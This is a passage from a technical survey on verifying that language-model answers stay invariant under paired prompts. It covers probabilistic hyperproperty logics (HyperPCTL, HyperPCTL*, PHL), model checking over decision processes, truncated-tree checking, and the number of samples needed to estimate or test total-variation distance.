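Let L be the set of labels, and let A_σ mean that the run from σ has reached an answer with a label in A. The invariance bound is then

∀σ ∀σ′. pair(σ, σ′) ⇒ ⋀ [P(◇A_σ) − P(◇A_σ′) ≤ ε], with the conjunction ⋀ ("and") running over all sets A ⊆ L.

Here pair(σ, σ′) is shorthand for the list of paired prompts. To write it out in HyperPCTL, one gives every prompt a label of its own and joins the pairs with "or". For the Great Wall prompts, the formula compares these probabilities:

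| Set A | After x | After x′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| disagree | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| unsure | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| agree or disagree | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| agree or unsure | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| disagree or unsure | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The table leaves out the empty set and the set of all labels, whose differences are always 0. TV is the largest difference over all sets, so the inequalities all hold exactly when TV is at most ε. The formula needs no absolute values, because if a set's difference is negative, its complement has a positive difference of the same size. This works only if every answer gets exactly one label, so answers that hit the length limit need a label too.

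Checking each label separately can miss a large TV, though it would be simpler. Suppose the opinion raises the probability of five out of ten labels by 0.04 each and lowers that of the other five by the same amount. Each change is within a tolerance of 0.05, but the TV is 0.20.

Ratio limits don't have this problem, because if a limit holds for every single answer, adding up the inequalities shows that it holds for every set of answers. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour also write differential privacy, which is a ratio limit, in HyperPCTL. Their example is a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully after tails. After heads, the participant tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who did the activity says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't with probability 1/4, so neither answer is more than three times as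 likely for one person as for the other. The TV between the two people's answers is 0.5, so a system can meet a ratio limit of 3 and still fail any reasonable invariance bound.

With k labels, the formula has 2ᵏ − 2 nontrivial inequalities, which is 6 for three labels, 1,022 for ten and over a million for twenty. But a checker written for this purpose needs only 2k numbers, the probability of each label after each prompt. It adds up the positive differences between the two prompts' probabilities to get the TV.

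### What HyperPCTL* and PHL add

Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, introduce HyperPCTL*, which names runs instead of start states. It also lets a formula apply any elementary function to probabilities. Since |z| = √(z²), the invariance bound shrinks to a single inequality:

½ Σ |P(◇a on run π) − P(◇a on run π′)| ≤ ε, with the sum over all labels a.

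Here π starts from x and π′ from x′. Logarithms are elementary functions, so the logic can also express bounds on KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

HyperPCTL* also allows one temporal operator directly inside another. A tester could therefore measure how often a reasoning model concludes "disagree" in its chain of thought but later agrees in its reply, and compare the rates with and without the user's opinion. Wang and colleagues check formulas by statistical model checking, which uses sampled runs instead of exact calculation.

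*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduces PHL, a logic for systems in which some events have no known probability. PHL combines statements about probabilities with statements about all pairs of runs. *Comparing HyperPCTL, HyperPCTL\*, and PHL* (Arapatsakos, 2024), a thesis, reports that it was still largely unknown how the three logics compare in expressive power. The thesis also rewrites the definition of HyperPCTL\* to remove what Arapatsakos saw as ambiguities. HyperPCTL is enough for a simple invariance bound.

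### When users and tools make choices

The Great Wall example ends after one answer. In a longer conversation, the user writes follow-up messages, and the model may call tools such as a search engine. Nobody knows the probability of each message or search result, and a specification may require the bound to hold whatever those probabilities are. The conversation should then be described as a *Markov decision process*, in which someone picks an action in each state and chance determines the next state. A rule for picking actions is called a scheduler, or strategy. Once it is fixed, the process becomes an ordinary Markov chain.

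Dimitrova and colleagues give a formula that fits this case well. It is satisfied when the program terminates with the same probability under any two strategies that always supply the same public inputs, even if their secret inputs differ. For a chatbot, the strategies would be two users who write identical follow-ups and differ only in the opinion they state.

Model checking for PHL is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every system and every formula. At about the same time, *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extended HyperPCTL to decision processes and proved that model checking for the extended logic is also undecidable.

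The range of possible strategies makes model checking difficult. A limit on a single probability can be checked by trying only the strategies that use neither memory nor randomness, because there are finitely many of them and they include ones that make the probability largest and smallest. A comparison may depend on values in between. Ábrahám and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that moves to the target and one that stays put, and ask for a strategy that reaches the target with probability exactly 0.5. Always moving gives 1, and always staying gives 0. Tossing a coin at every step also gives 1, because the coin eventually lands on "move". Reaching 0.5 requires both randomness and memory, as in a strategy that tosses the coin once and remembers the result.

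Undecidability depends on runs of unlimited length, so it is less of an obstacle for chatbots. If every conversation ends after a fixed number of tokens, a strategy consists of finitely many probabilities, and the question reduces to polynomial inequalities. Algorithms can decide these in principle, but only with an enormous amount of computation.

Dimitrova and colleagues give two partial methods for the general case, one for proving formulas and one for refuting them. The proof method checks a larger class of strategies, in which a single strategy sees and controls both runs, so a requirement that holds for all of these also holds for separate strategies. The refutation method looks for a counterexample among strategies with limited memory.

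Model checking is much easier for a narrower class of formulas, those that compare a weighted sum of probabilities of reaching targets with a number. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) study these in *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*. The difference P(◇A_σ) − P(◇A_σ′) is such a sum, with weights 1 and −1. Their algorithm treats the weights as rewards for reaching the targets and finds the largest and smallest expected reward. Every value in between is also possible, by choosing randomly at the start between the two strategies that give these extremes.

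| Strategies allowed | What the formula compares | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Anything in HyperPCTL or PHL | Undecidable |
| No memory or randomness | Anything in HyperPCTL, with one strategy quantifier | NP-complete for "some strategy", coNP-complete for "every strategy" |
| Any | A weighted sum of probabilities with a number | PSPACE-hard, solvable in exponential time |
| Any | The same, when every target ends the run | Polynomial time |
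| No memory or randomness | Two probabilities, for exact equality | Strongly NP-complete |

The NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard. Exact equality is harder to check with simple strategies because they cannot randomize to reach intermediate values.

A run ends when it reaches a labeled, finished answer, so the invariance bound falls in the polynomial row, with one query for each set of labels. A strategy violates the bound if it breaks at least one inequality, so the checker can search for violations of each inequality separately.

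Their motivating example shows what a tolerance can achieve. John von Neumann proposed a way to get a fair coin toss from a biased coin, which is to toss it twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. Gerlach and colleagues let an adversary choose the coin's bias before each toss, anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61. The two outcomes are then no longer exactly equally likely, but the algorithm verifies that they are within 0.05 of each other whatever the adversary does. (The largest possible gap is about 0.04.)

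*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several comparisons at once. This helps an engineer design a strategy, such as a rule for choosing between tools, that keeps all the differences within ε. One test checked whether some choice of biases between 0.59 and 0.61 could make two dice-rolling procedures approximately fair. The better procedure needed a tolerance of 0.13 and the other 0.15. The prototype solves some standard benchmarks orders of magnitude faster than tools for the general logics.

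Gerlach and colleagues point out that a strategy with memory can act differently from different start states, even when the formula uses the same strategy for both. For conversations, the fast algorithm therefore compares the highest probability of "agree" that any user could produce after x with the lowest that any user could produce after x′. If the user can include "please just say that you agree" in one conversation and omit it from the other, every model that obeys the request fails the check.

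The intended requirement has to force the same follow-ups in both conversations, so the formula must relate the two runs step by step. PHL can do this, as in the formula about public inputs. So can PHyperLTL, which Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues designed for planning by agents that cannot observe each other (*Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, 2025), but it is undecidable too. A practical alternative is to write out a fixed list of follow-ups and check each one as an ordinary Markov chain.

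### How large a language model's chain is

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the chain helps little when the chain is a language model, because the chain is so large. With a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, there are about 8 × 10²⁵ possible texts of five tokens. Top-k truncation with k = 20 reduces this to 3.2 million, but there are still about 10 trillion possible texts of ten tokens and more than 10⁶⁵⁰ of 500 tokens.

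Model checkers often shrink a chain by merging states that behave alike from then on. This rarely works for a language model, because the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so two different beginnings generally lead to different probabilities. However, the checker can stop extending a text as soon as its label is certain. If the prompt asks for a single word and each permitted word is one token, one calculation per prompt gives the exact distribution.

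Comparing the prompts adds little computation. Gerlach and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that a formula comparing probabilities of separate events needs no self-composition once the strategies are fixed. The checker can therefore analyse the tree of answers to x and then the tree of answers to x′. If each tree has 255,000 states, it analyses 510,000 states instead of 65 billion pairs of states.

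### Checking a truncated tree

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) makes the problem smaller by leaving out unlikely tokens. Its tool, LLMChecker, computes the model's next-token distribution for a given text. It keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has k tokens, then repeats the process for each new text up to a chosen length. At each step, it assigns the probability of the omitted tokens to a separate end state. A scoring method gives each text a number, such as a sentiment score, and Storm, an existing model checker, computes the probability of reaching a given score.

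The approach relies on most of the probability being concentrated in a few tokens. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens had on average 90% of the probability in Google's small Gemma models, while Llama 2 needed more. The main experiments used short openings and small open models:

| Opening and question | Model | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because": male-leaning text within 5 tokens | Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 0.0003 |
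| Same | Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 0.0020 |
| Same | Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 0.0224 |
| Same | Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| The first words of *Lolita*: close match with the original after 5 tokens | Gemma-2B | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| Same | Gemma-7B | 1,823 | 0.33 |

For Mistral, female-leaning text had a probability of 0.0030. Building and checking Mistral's tree for male-leaning text took about 13 hours for five tokens of output. Gemma-7B and BERT produced no useful output on the first opening.

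One experiment comes close to testing invariance. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with one of four other words and found that "athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning text significantly more often than "contestant" and "jock". However, they wrote the formulas in PCTL, so each run covered one prompt, and they compared the results outside the logic.

The results that Gross and colleagues describe as exact are exact only for the truncated tree. The full model may behave differently, because the missing branches could contain anything. With α = 0.8 and five tokens, the tree is guaranteed to keep only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability, and less where the limit of k tokens applies. The true probability for Mistral is therefore at least 0.0365, but based on these settings alone it could be as high as 0.7. The synonym test used α = 0.95 and three tokens, which can leave out 14% of the probability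 or more, so a difference between two synonyms that is smaller than the omitted probability might vanish or reverse in the full model.

The actual loss may be much smaller than these limits. In a two-token test on Gemma-2B, lowering the cap from 32,000 tokens to 9 cut the tree from 9,637 states to 499. The computed probability of a rare event fell only from 0.005 to 0.004, though that is still a relative drop of a fifth.

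The effect on a TV bound is easy to work out. Let r and r′ be the total probabilities that the truncation leaves out after x and x′. Let D be half the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities that remain in the two trees. Putting the missing probability back can change that sum by at most r + r′, so

D − (r + r′)/2 ≤ TV ≤ D + (r + r′)/2.

Suppose the tool leaves out a tenth of every label's probability in the Great Wall example. The remaining probabilities are 0.09, 0.72 and 0.09 after x, and 0.27, 0.54 and 0.09 after x′. D is then 0.18, and the TV lies between 0.08 and 0.28, so the model violates a tolerance of 0.05, but the bounds don't settle whether it meets a tolerance of 0.25.

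Proving that a model satisfies a strict bound requires a nearly complete tree. Even if D is 0, a tolerance of 0.05 allows the tool to leave out at most 5% of the probability on average. To guarantee this, it must keep about 99% of the probability at each step for a five-token output and 99.99% for a 500-token output, and every extra token it keeps adds branches. Violations are easier to prove because the tool can stop as soon as the lower limit exceeds ε. It would reach that point faster by always extending the most likely unfinished text first.

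If the server truncates in the same way, no probability is missing, and the tree would describe the server's sampling exactly if the probabilities of the remaining tokens were rescaled to add up to 1. Gross and colleagues considered this rescaling but preferred to stay close to the original model. With rescaling, a tester whose specification includes the server's sampling settings could check the bound exactly, as long as the answers are short.

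### Proving closeness with a coupling

A model checker has to visit every state, but one can sometimes avoid this by writing a proof based on the program's text. *Relational Hoare logic* is a set of rules for proving that two runs of a program stay related. Finkbeiner traces it to Nick Benton in 2004, and Gilles Barthe and colleagues later developed a probabilistic version for programs that make random draws. To prove that two runs have similar outputs, one constructs a coupling of the runs statement by statement. If the coupling makes the outputs equal except with probability δ, the TV between the output distributions is at most δ.

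In the survey about the embarrassing activity, the proof lets two participants, one who did it and one who didn't, share coins. If the first coin lands heads, both follow the second coin and give the same answer. They differ only if the first coin lands tails, so the TV distance is at most ½, which matches the exact value. Self-composition would run the two participants with independent coins, whereas a relational proof can choose how the random draws correspond, and a good choice shortens the argument.

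Such proofs don't have to grow with the number of states. For example, a program might encrypt an n-bit message by flipping each bit where a random key has a 1. To compare two messages, we pair each key for the first with the key for the second that differs from it exactly where the messages differ. Both keys in a pair produce the same encrypted text, so the two messages have identical distributions of encrypted texts. This proof is the same for any n, whereas a model checker would have 2ⁿ keys to cover.

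The token-by-token coupling in the previous section is a proof of this kind. It takes only a few lines for answers of any length, but it assumes a limit on the distance between the next-token distributions, and someone has to show that this limit holds for every possible partial answer. Proof rules work on the structure of a program, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned parameters. Gross and colleagues note that most methods for verifying neural networks depend on the network's architecture and size. For long answers from a large model, a tester therefore has to estimate the distance from samples.

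## How many sampled answers does a check need?

When a tester sees only finished answers, the number of samples a check needs depends mostly on how small a difference it must detect and how many kinds of answer it distinguishes. The number of possible texts has no effect if the tester gives each text one of a few labels, so sampling can handle answers too long for an exact model checker. Comparing the texts themselves takes many more samples.

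### Two possible answers

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p to prompt x and probability q to prompt x′, and the tester draws N independent answers to each. The share of "yes" among the answers to x has variance p(1 − p)/N, which is largest when p is 0.5. The difference between the two shares has variance p(1 − p)/N + q(1 − q)/N, which is at most 1/(2N). For large N, the estimated gap lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the true gap 95% of the time, so the margin of error m is at most

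m = 1.96/√(2N), which gives N = 1.92/m².

A margin of ±0.05 takes about 770 answers per prompt, and a margin of ±0.01 takes about 19,200. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

No statistical test can avoid this scaling. Suppose a tester knows that the model answers "yes" to x exactly half the time, and only has to decide whether the probability for x′ is 0.5 or 0.5 + ε. The KL divergence between the two cases is about 2ε² for one answer, and so about 2nε² for n independent answers. By Pinsker's inequality, the TV between the two distributions of n answers is at most about ε√n. The best guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, so being right 95% of the time requires a TV of 0.9, and therefore at least about 0.81/ε² answers, which is about 320 for ε = 0.05 and 8,100 for ε = 0.01.

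These figures are for probabilities near 0.5 and a fixed margin. To decide whether a model meets a tolerance, the tester only needs a margin smaller than the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. In the Great Wall example, the gap for "agree" is 0.20. With a tolerance of 0.05, 200 answers per prompt detect the violation in about 97% of attempts. With a tolerance of 0.25, the model complies, but showing this equally reliably takes about 1,800 answers per prompt, nine times as many, because the true gap is a third as far from the tolerance. If the gap were exactly equal to the tolerance, no number of answers would be enough to decide.

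### More than two labels

With K labels, the obvious way to estimate the TV is to replace each probability with the observed share of answers:

TV̂ = ½ Σ |P̂(a) − Q̂(a)|.

This *plug-in estimate* is too high on average. The two shares differ by chance even when the probabilities are equal, and the absolute value makes every such difference positive, so the errors can't cancel.

The size of the bias is easy to work out when the two distributions are the same. The difference between the shares for label a is then roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance 2P(a)(1 − P(a))/N. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. Adding up K equally likely labels gives an average estimate of

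√((K − 1)/(πN)).

For ten labels and 100 answers per prompt, this is 0.17, although the true distance is 0. Getting the average down to 0.05 takes about 1,150 answers per prompt. With 1,000 equally likely labels, most labels never appear in 100 answers, and the average estimate for two identical distributions is about 0.91. (The formula assumes that each label appears several times, so it doesn't apply there.)

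Even with only three labels, a model can fail a check because of sampling error alone. If a tester compares two sets of 100 answers to the plain Great Wall question, the average estimate is 0.056, and the model would fail a tolerance of 0.05 almost half the time. The bias is smaller when the distributions differ, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a large difference. Comparing x with x′ gives about 0.22 on average instead of the true 0.20, and the excess comes almost entirely from "unsure", whose probability doesn't change.

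One remedy is to split the sample, using half of the answers to find the set of labels that seem more common after x′ and the other half to estimate the gap for that set. The problem is then a yes-or-no question again, because each answer is either in the set or not. The gap for any one set is at most the TV, so the result is an unbiased estimate of a lower bound on the TV, however many labels there are.

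A tester can also keep all the answers and put a confidence bound around the plug-in estimate. The bound combines two facts:

- *The bias has a known direction and a maximum size.* The average of TV̂ is never below the true TV, and exceeds it by at most √((K − 1)/(2N)) for any pair of distributions.
- *The estimate stays near its average.* Changing one of the 2N answers moves TV̂ by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about quantities that no single observation can move far, then limits the probability that TV̂ falls t or more below its average to e^(−Nt²). The same limit applies above the average.

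It follows that each of these statements holds with probability at least 1 − α:

TV ≤ TV̂ + √(ln(1/α)/N)

TV ≥ TV̂ − √((K − 1)/(2N)) − √(ln(1/α)/N).

Suppose a check uses ten labels and 100 answers per prompt, and the estimate is 0.17. Setting α to 0.025 on each side then gives a 95% interval from 0 to 0.36, which is too wide to be of much use.

The upper limit doesn't contain K, because the bias can only make the limit too cautious. But a model passes only if TV̂ is small, and getting a small TV̂ takes more answers when there are more labels. Suppose the two distributions are identical and uniform over ten labels. The 95% upper limit typically falls to 0.05 only after about 4,700 answers per prompt. For 95% confidence in all the limits together across 1,000 pairs of prompts, α has to be 0.05/1,000 for each pair. That only doubles the number of answers per prompt, to about 9,400, but the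 whole check takes 19 million answers.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A fixed sample size wastes answers when the result is obvious early. Wang and colleagues check HyperPCTL* formulas with the *sequential probability ratio test*, which decides after every sample whether to continue. The statistician Abraham Wald published the test in 1945.

Suppose the tester is checking a single probability, and the formula requires the model to answer "agree" to x′ with probability above 0.2. The tester chooses a small δ, say 0.05, and compares the hypotheses that the probability is 0.2 − δ = 0.15 and that it is 0.2 + δ = 0.25. Each "agree" is 0.25/0.15 times as likely under the higher value, so it adds ln(0.25/0.15) = 0.51 to a running score. Any other answer subtracts ln(0.85/0.75) = 0.13. For error rates of 1%, the tester stops when the score reaches ln 99 = 4.6 or −4.6. If the true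 probability is 0.30, the score rises by 0.066 per answer on average, so the test takes about 70 answers.

The range between 0.15 and 0.25 is called the *indifference region*. The error rates hold only if the true probability lies outside it. The test still stops if the true probability is 0.2, but either result is then about equally likely. The region can't be removed, because with δ = 0 the two hypotheses would be the same.

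An invariance bound compares two probabilities, so its boundary is a line rather than a single threshold. The pairs (p, q) with |p − q| ≤ ε form a diagonal band across a square. Both (0.10, 0.15) and (0.50, 0.55) lie on the edge of the band for ε = 0.05, but the second pair takes more answers to estimate with the same precision because probabilities near 0.5 produce noisier counts. Wang and colleagues therefore surround the whole edge with an indifference region, which lies between a slightly smaller band and a slightly larger one. Comparing more probabilities gives the region more dimensions.

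If the observed shares lie inside the smaller band after a round of sampling, their algorithm finds the pair outside the larger band that best explains the data. This pair is the strongest alternative to the conclusion that the model complies. The algorithm then finds the pair in the smaller band that is hardest to distinguish from that alternative, as measured by KL divergence, and computes the score for the two pairs. If the shares lie outside the larger band, it does the reverse, and if they lie in between, it draws more samples. The method needs the set of acceptable probabilities to be convex, as it is for a bound on TV. As written, it draws separate samples for each probability in the formula, but a version for invariance bounds could reuse each answer for all the labels.

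Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on four security problems, with error rates of 1% and 100 runs for each setting:

| System | What the formula compares | Samples, δ = 0.01 | Samples, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login code of a chat server | Running times with different secret keys | 370–610 | 2,200–6,200 |
| 20 to 100 parallel threads | Public output for two secret inputs | 650–770 | 6,600–7,600 |
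| 100 or 1,000 "dining cryptographers", who find out whether one of them paid but not who | Public result for two values of a private coin toss | 280–1,100 | not tested |
| Randomised memory cache | No misses against exactly one miss | 110–1,200 | 1,000–11,000 |

The model of 1,000 cryptographers has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, far too many for exact model checking, but about 1,000 samples were enough. Every setting averaged 30 seconds or less on a laptop.

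In most settings, making δ ten times smaller took about ten times as many samples, rather than the hundred times the 1/ε² law might suggest, because the true probabilities were far from the threshold. For a single probability, the score changes by about 2δg/(p(1 − p)) per answer, where p is the threshold and g is its distance from the true probability. The sample size is therefore proportional to 1/(δg), and it grows with 1/δ² only when g is about δ. The cryptographers' results fit this pattern. Their protocol treats both coin values alike, so g is the tolerance, and doubling the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.1 and then to 0.2 roughly halved the sample size each time, from 1,000 to 520 to 280.

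One step in the proof of the algorithm's error rates relies on a higher average score making the test more likely to stop correctly, which isn't true in general. In the experiments, though, the algorithm gave the right answer in at least 98 of 100 runs in every setting.

### A Bayesian version

*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) avoids the indifference region for formulas without nested probabilities. Its method starts with a prior distribution over the unknown probabilities, usually a uniform one. The *Bayes factor* is the average probability of the data over the values that satisfy the formula, divided by the average over the values that violate it. For error limits of 1%, the algorithm accepts the formula when the factor reaches 100, rejects it when the factor falls to 1/100, and otherwise doubles the sample size.

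Their test case is a pair of robots that move at random on a grid. The formula requires that they collide with probability at most 0.5 within a given number of steps. On larger grids the robots start too far apart to meet in three steps, so no sample contains a collision. With a uniform prior, n samples without a collision give a Bayes factor of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. The factor is 31 for four samples and 511 for eight, so the algorithm stops at eight, as it did in the experiments.

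The sequential test failed to decide these same cases within 30 minutes. Das and Prabhakar explain that a collision probability of 0 always falls in the indifference region, but the failure seems to come from their implementation, which treats 0 as an edge of the acceptable region. A probability of 0 is as far below the threshold of 0.5 as possible, and Wald's test of 0.49 against 0.51 would stop after 115 samples without a collision.

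Where both methods reached a decision, the Bayesian one usually needed far fewer samples, such as 20 instead of 256 on a 4 × 4 grid with three steps. Much of this advantage comes from the sequential test's narrow indifference region, which requires many samples when the true value is far from the threshold. With eight steps on the same grid, where the formula is false, the Bayesian test needed slightly more samples than the sequential test (3,818 against 3,604). The choice of prior also affects the sample size somewhat, with averages ranging from 122 to 208 in one experiment.

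The Bayesian error limits are averages over the prior, so if the true gap is just above the tolerance, the test can accept the model much more often than 1% of the time. The software also handles only formulas that confine each probability to its own interval. An invariance bound relates two probabilities, so a tester would have to extend the software before using it for paired prompts.

Checking a nested formula takes many more samples because each outer sample requires a complete inner test. In the robot experiments, the sequential test never finished checking a nested formula within 30 minutes, while the Bayesian test finished in seconds.

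### Counting repeated answers

A few labels may be too coarse if, for example, a tester wants to compare distributions over a million possible company names. With k possible answers, learning an arbitrary distribution to within a distance ε takes a number of samples proportional to k/ε², but testing only whether two distributions are equal can take far fewer than k samples.

The trick, which Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, used for this problem, is to count *collisions*, or pairs of samples that are the same. Two answers to x agree with probability Σ P(a)², two answers to x′ agree with probability Σ Q(a)², and one answer to each agree with probability Σ P(a)Q(a). These give the squared distance between the distributions:

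Σ (P(a) − Q(a))² = Σ P(a)² + Σ Q(a)² − 2 Σ P(a)Q(a).

In the Great Wall example, this is 0.66 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.08. The two terms for repeats within a prompt correct for how spread out the answers are, which a raw count of mismatches does not do.

Collisions are informative even in small samples because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. A sample of 1,000 answers contains about 500,000 pairs. If a million answers are equally likely, the sample should contain about 0.5 collisions on average, although it covers only a thousandth of the possible answers. A few thousand answers would produce several collisions.

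However, squared distance is a poor substitute for TV. If two distributions are each uniform over half a million answers and share none, their TV is 1 but their squared distance is only 0.000004. Random variation in the counts of common answers can also hide differences among rare ones. Batu and colleagues therefore compare the common answers directly and use collisions only for the rest.

Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, replace this two-part procedure with a single formula. If answer a appears X times after x and Y times after x′, they calculate

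Z = Σ ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y),

summing over all answers that appear, and report a difference if Z exceeds a constant times the square root of the sample size. If a is equally likely after both prompts, its X + Y appearances fall to the two prompts like tosses of a fair coin. The average of (X − Y)² is then X + Y, so each term averages zero. Dividing by X + Y keeps common answers from swamping the sum. An answer that appears only once contributes exactly zero, so all the evidence comes from repeats. If the Great Wall counts are 10, 80 and 10 after x and 30, 60 and 10 after x′, Z is 9.9. For equal distributions it would be near zero, give or take about 2.

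A procedure that tells equal distributions from distributions at least ε apart is called a *closeness test*. Chan and colleagues prove that this one needs a number of samples proportional to the larger of

k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and k^(1/2)/ε²,

and that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The second expression is larger when k is below about 1/ε⁴. It is also the cost of *identity testing*, in which the tester knows one distribution exactly and samples only from the other. Knowing one distribution helps when k is large because the tester then knows which answers are common, and doesn't need to learn this from the samples.

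### What a tolerance costs

A closeness test may reject two distributions that are only 0.001 apart, so it is a poor fit for paired prompts, whose answer distributions are almost never exactly equal. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) raise the same objection more generally in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, calling it unrealistic to assume that anyone knows a distribution precisely and noting that statisticians have long criticised tests of exact equality.

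Checking an invariance bound with ε above zero requires a *tolerant test*. The test must reliably accept every pair of distributions at most ε1 apart and reliably reject every pair at least ε2 apart, where ε2 is larger than ε1. It may give either result for distances in between. For example, a tester might set ε1 to 0.05 and ε2 to 0.10.

Tolerating small changes makes the problem harder because collisions measure squared distance, which can be larger for the change with the smaller TV. Suppose there are a million possible answers. If a probability of 0.05 moves from one answer to another, the TV is 0.05 and the squared distance is 0.005. If a probability of 0.10 moves, spread evenly over all the answers, the TV is 0.10 but the squared distance is only 0.00000004. A tolerant test has to accept the first change and reject the second, even though the first has the larger squared distance. Treating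 common answers separately fixes this example, but the same problem remains among the rare answers, and resolving it takes nearly enough data to learn their probabilities.

Canonne and colleagues show that the additional cost depends on the ratio ρ = ε1/ε2². To the cost of a closeness test for ε2, a tolerant test adds at least an amount proportional to

(k/log k) × max(ρ, ρ²).

The paper's own algorithm needs more samples than the lower limit by a factor of log k. When ε1 is a fixed fraction of ε2, such as half, other known algorithms match the limit. Estimating the TV distance to within ε takes about k/(ε² log k) samples, only slightly fewer than learning the distributions.

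The following table works out these rates with natural logarithms and all unknown constants set to 1. (The papers measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the TV, but this too changes only the constants.)

| Task | k = 10 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell TV = 0 from TV ≥ 0.10 | 320 | 215,000 |
| Tell TV ≤ 0.05 from TV ≥ 0.10 | 430 | 2 million |
| Estimate TV to within 0.05 | 1,700 | 29 million |
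| Learn both distributions to within 0.05 | 4,000 | 400 million |

The required sample sizes could be several times larger or smaller, so the table is better for judging how they grow than for planning an experiment. Tolerance adds little to the sample size when there are ten labels, and the formulas for large k offer no improvement over the simple confidence bound. With a million possible answers, a tolerant check needs about nine times as many samples.

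A very small tolerance adds little to the number of sampled answers a check needs. With a million possible answers and ε2 = 0.10, the algorithm by Canonne and colleagues needs k × max(ρ, ρ²) additional samples, which is fewer than the closeness test itself needs as long as ε1 is at most about 0.002. The older test by Batu and colleagues guarantees acceptance in this case only up to a TV of 0.000025. Both limits are far below a practical tolerance such as 0.05.

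### Why free text is out of reach

The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, so even testing whether strings come from a known distribution takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, as Price and colleagues point out. For strings of length 100, that is more than 10¹⁵ samples. A language model has many more than two options at each step. If the server keeps only 20 tokens per step, there are still about 10 trillion possible ten-token texts, and the formula for closeness testing gives roughly 10 billion answers per prompt to tell equal distributions from ones 0.10 apart.

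These are worst-case figures, for distributions that may spread their probability over all possible texts. If a few hundred texts have nearly all the probability, as they might for short factual answers, the effective k is a few hundred. Canonne and colleagues make this precise for identity testing, where the number of samples needed depends on the known distribution after removing its least likely answers, up to a total probability of about ε². This helps little with essays, because no small set of texts has most of the probability.

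A tester who collects 10,000 essays after each prompt will probably never see the same essay twice. If no essay repeats, every term of Z is zero and the plug-in estimate is exactly 1. The tester would get these results whether the model ignored the user's opinion completely or could never write the same essay after both prompts.

But sampling can still reveal a violation. The tester can train a classifier on half of the essays to guess which prompt produced each one, then test it on the other half. No classifier can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so if its true accuracy is 60%, the TV is at least 0.20. About 770 new essays per prompt are enough to measure, to within ±0.05, the difference in how often it guesses a given prompt for the two sets of essays. If the classifier does no better than chance, the TV could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

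### When the tester knows the form of the distribution

Additional assumptions can make texts easier to test. Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025), in *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, study the case where the tester has a *weighted automaton* for one of the distributions, which is a machine with finitely many states that writes one symbol with each move. Each move has a weight. The probability of a string is found by multiplying the weights along each way to write it, then adding the products. To compare answers to paired prompts x and x′, the method would need an automaton that exactly describes the distribution of answers to x, and would then test sampled answers to x′ against it.

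The automaton's strings become exponentially less likely as they get longer, so the tester can compute a length beyond which their total probability is below ε/3, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The tester discards samples longer than this and runs a tolerant identity test on the rest. This takes about √k/ε² + k/log k samples, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, where k is now the number of strings up to the cut-off length.

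How much this helps depends on how quickly the automaton stops. Suppose it writes zeros and ones, and ε is 0.1. If it stops with probability 0.5 after each symbol, the cut-off is five symbols, so there are only 62 strings and the formula gives about 800 samples. If it stops with probability 0.1, the cut-off is 33 symbols, there are 17 billion strings, and the formula gives over 700 million samples. With the Qwen vocabulary, a cut-off of just five tokens would require about 10²⁴ samples.

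The paper's test is meant to accept distributions less than ε apart and reject those more than 5ε/3 apart, with 80% confidence. The argument doesn't fully support this, because the inner test separates distances of ε/3 and ε, so it guarantees acceptance only up to ε/3. Discarding long samples could also hide a model that differs mainly in its long answers. A follow-up, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026), adds a check that rejects if more than a fraction ε/3 of the samples exceed the length cut-off.

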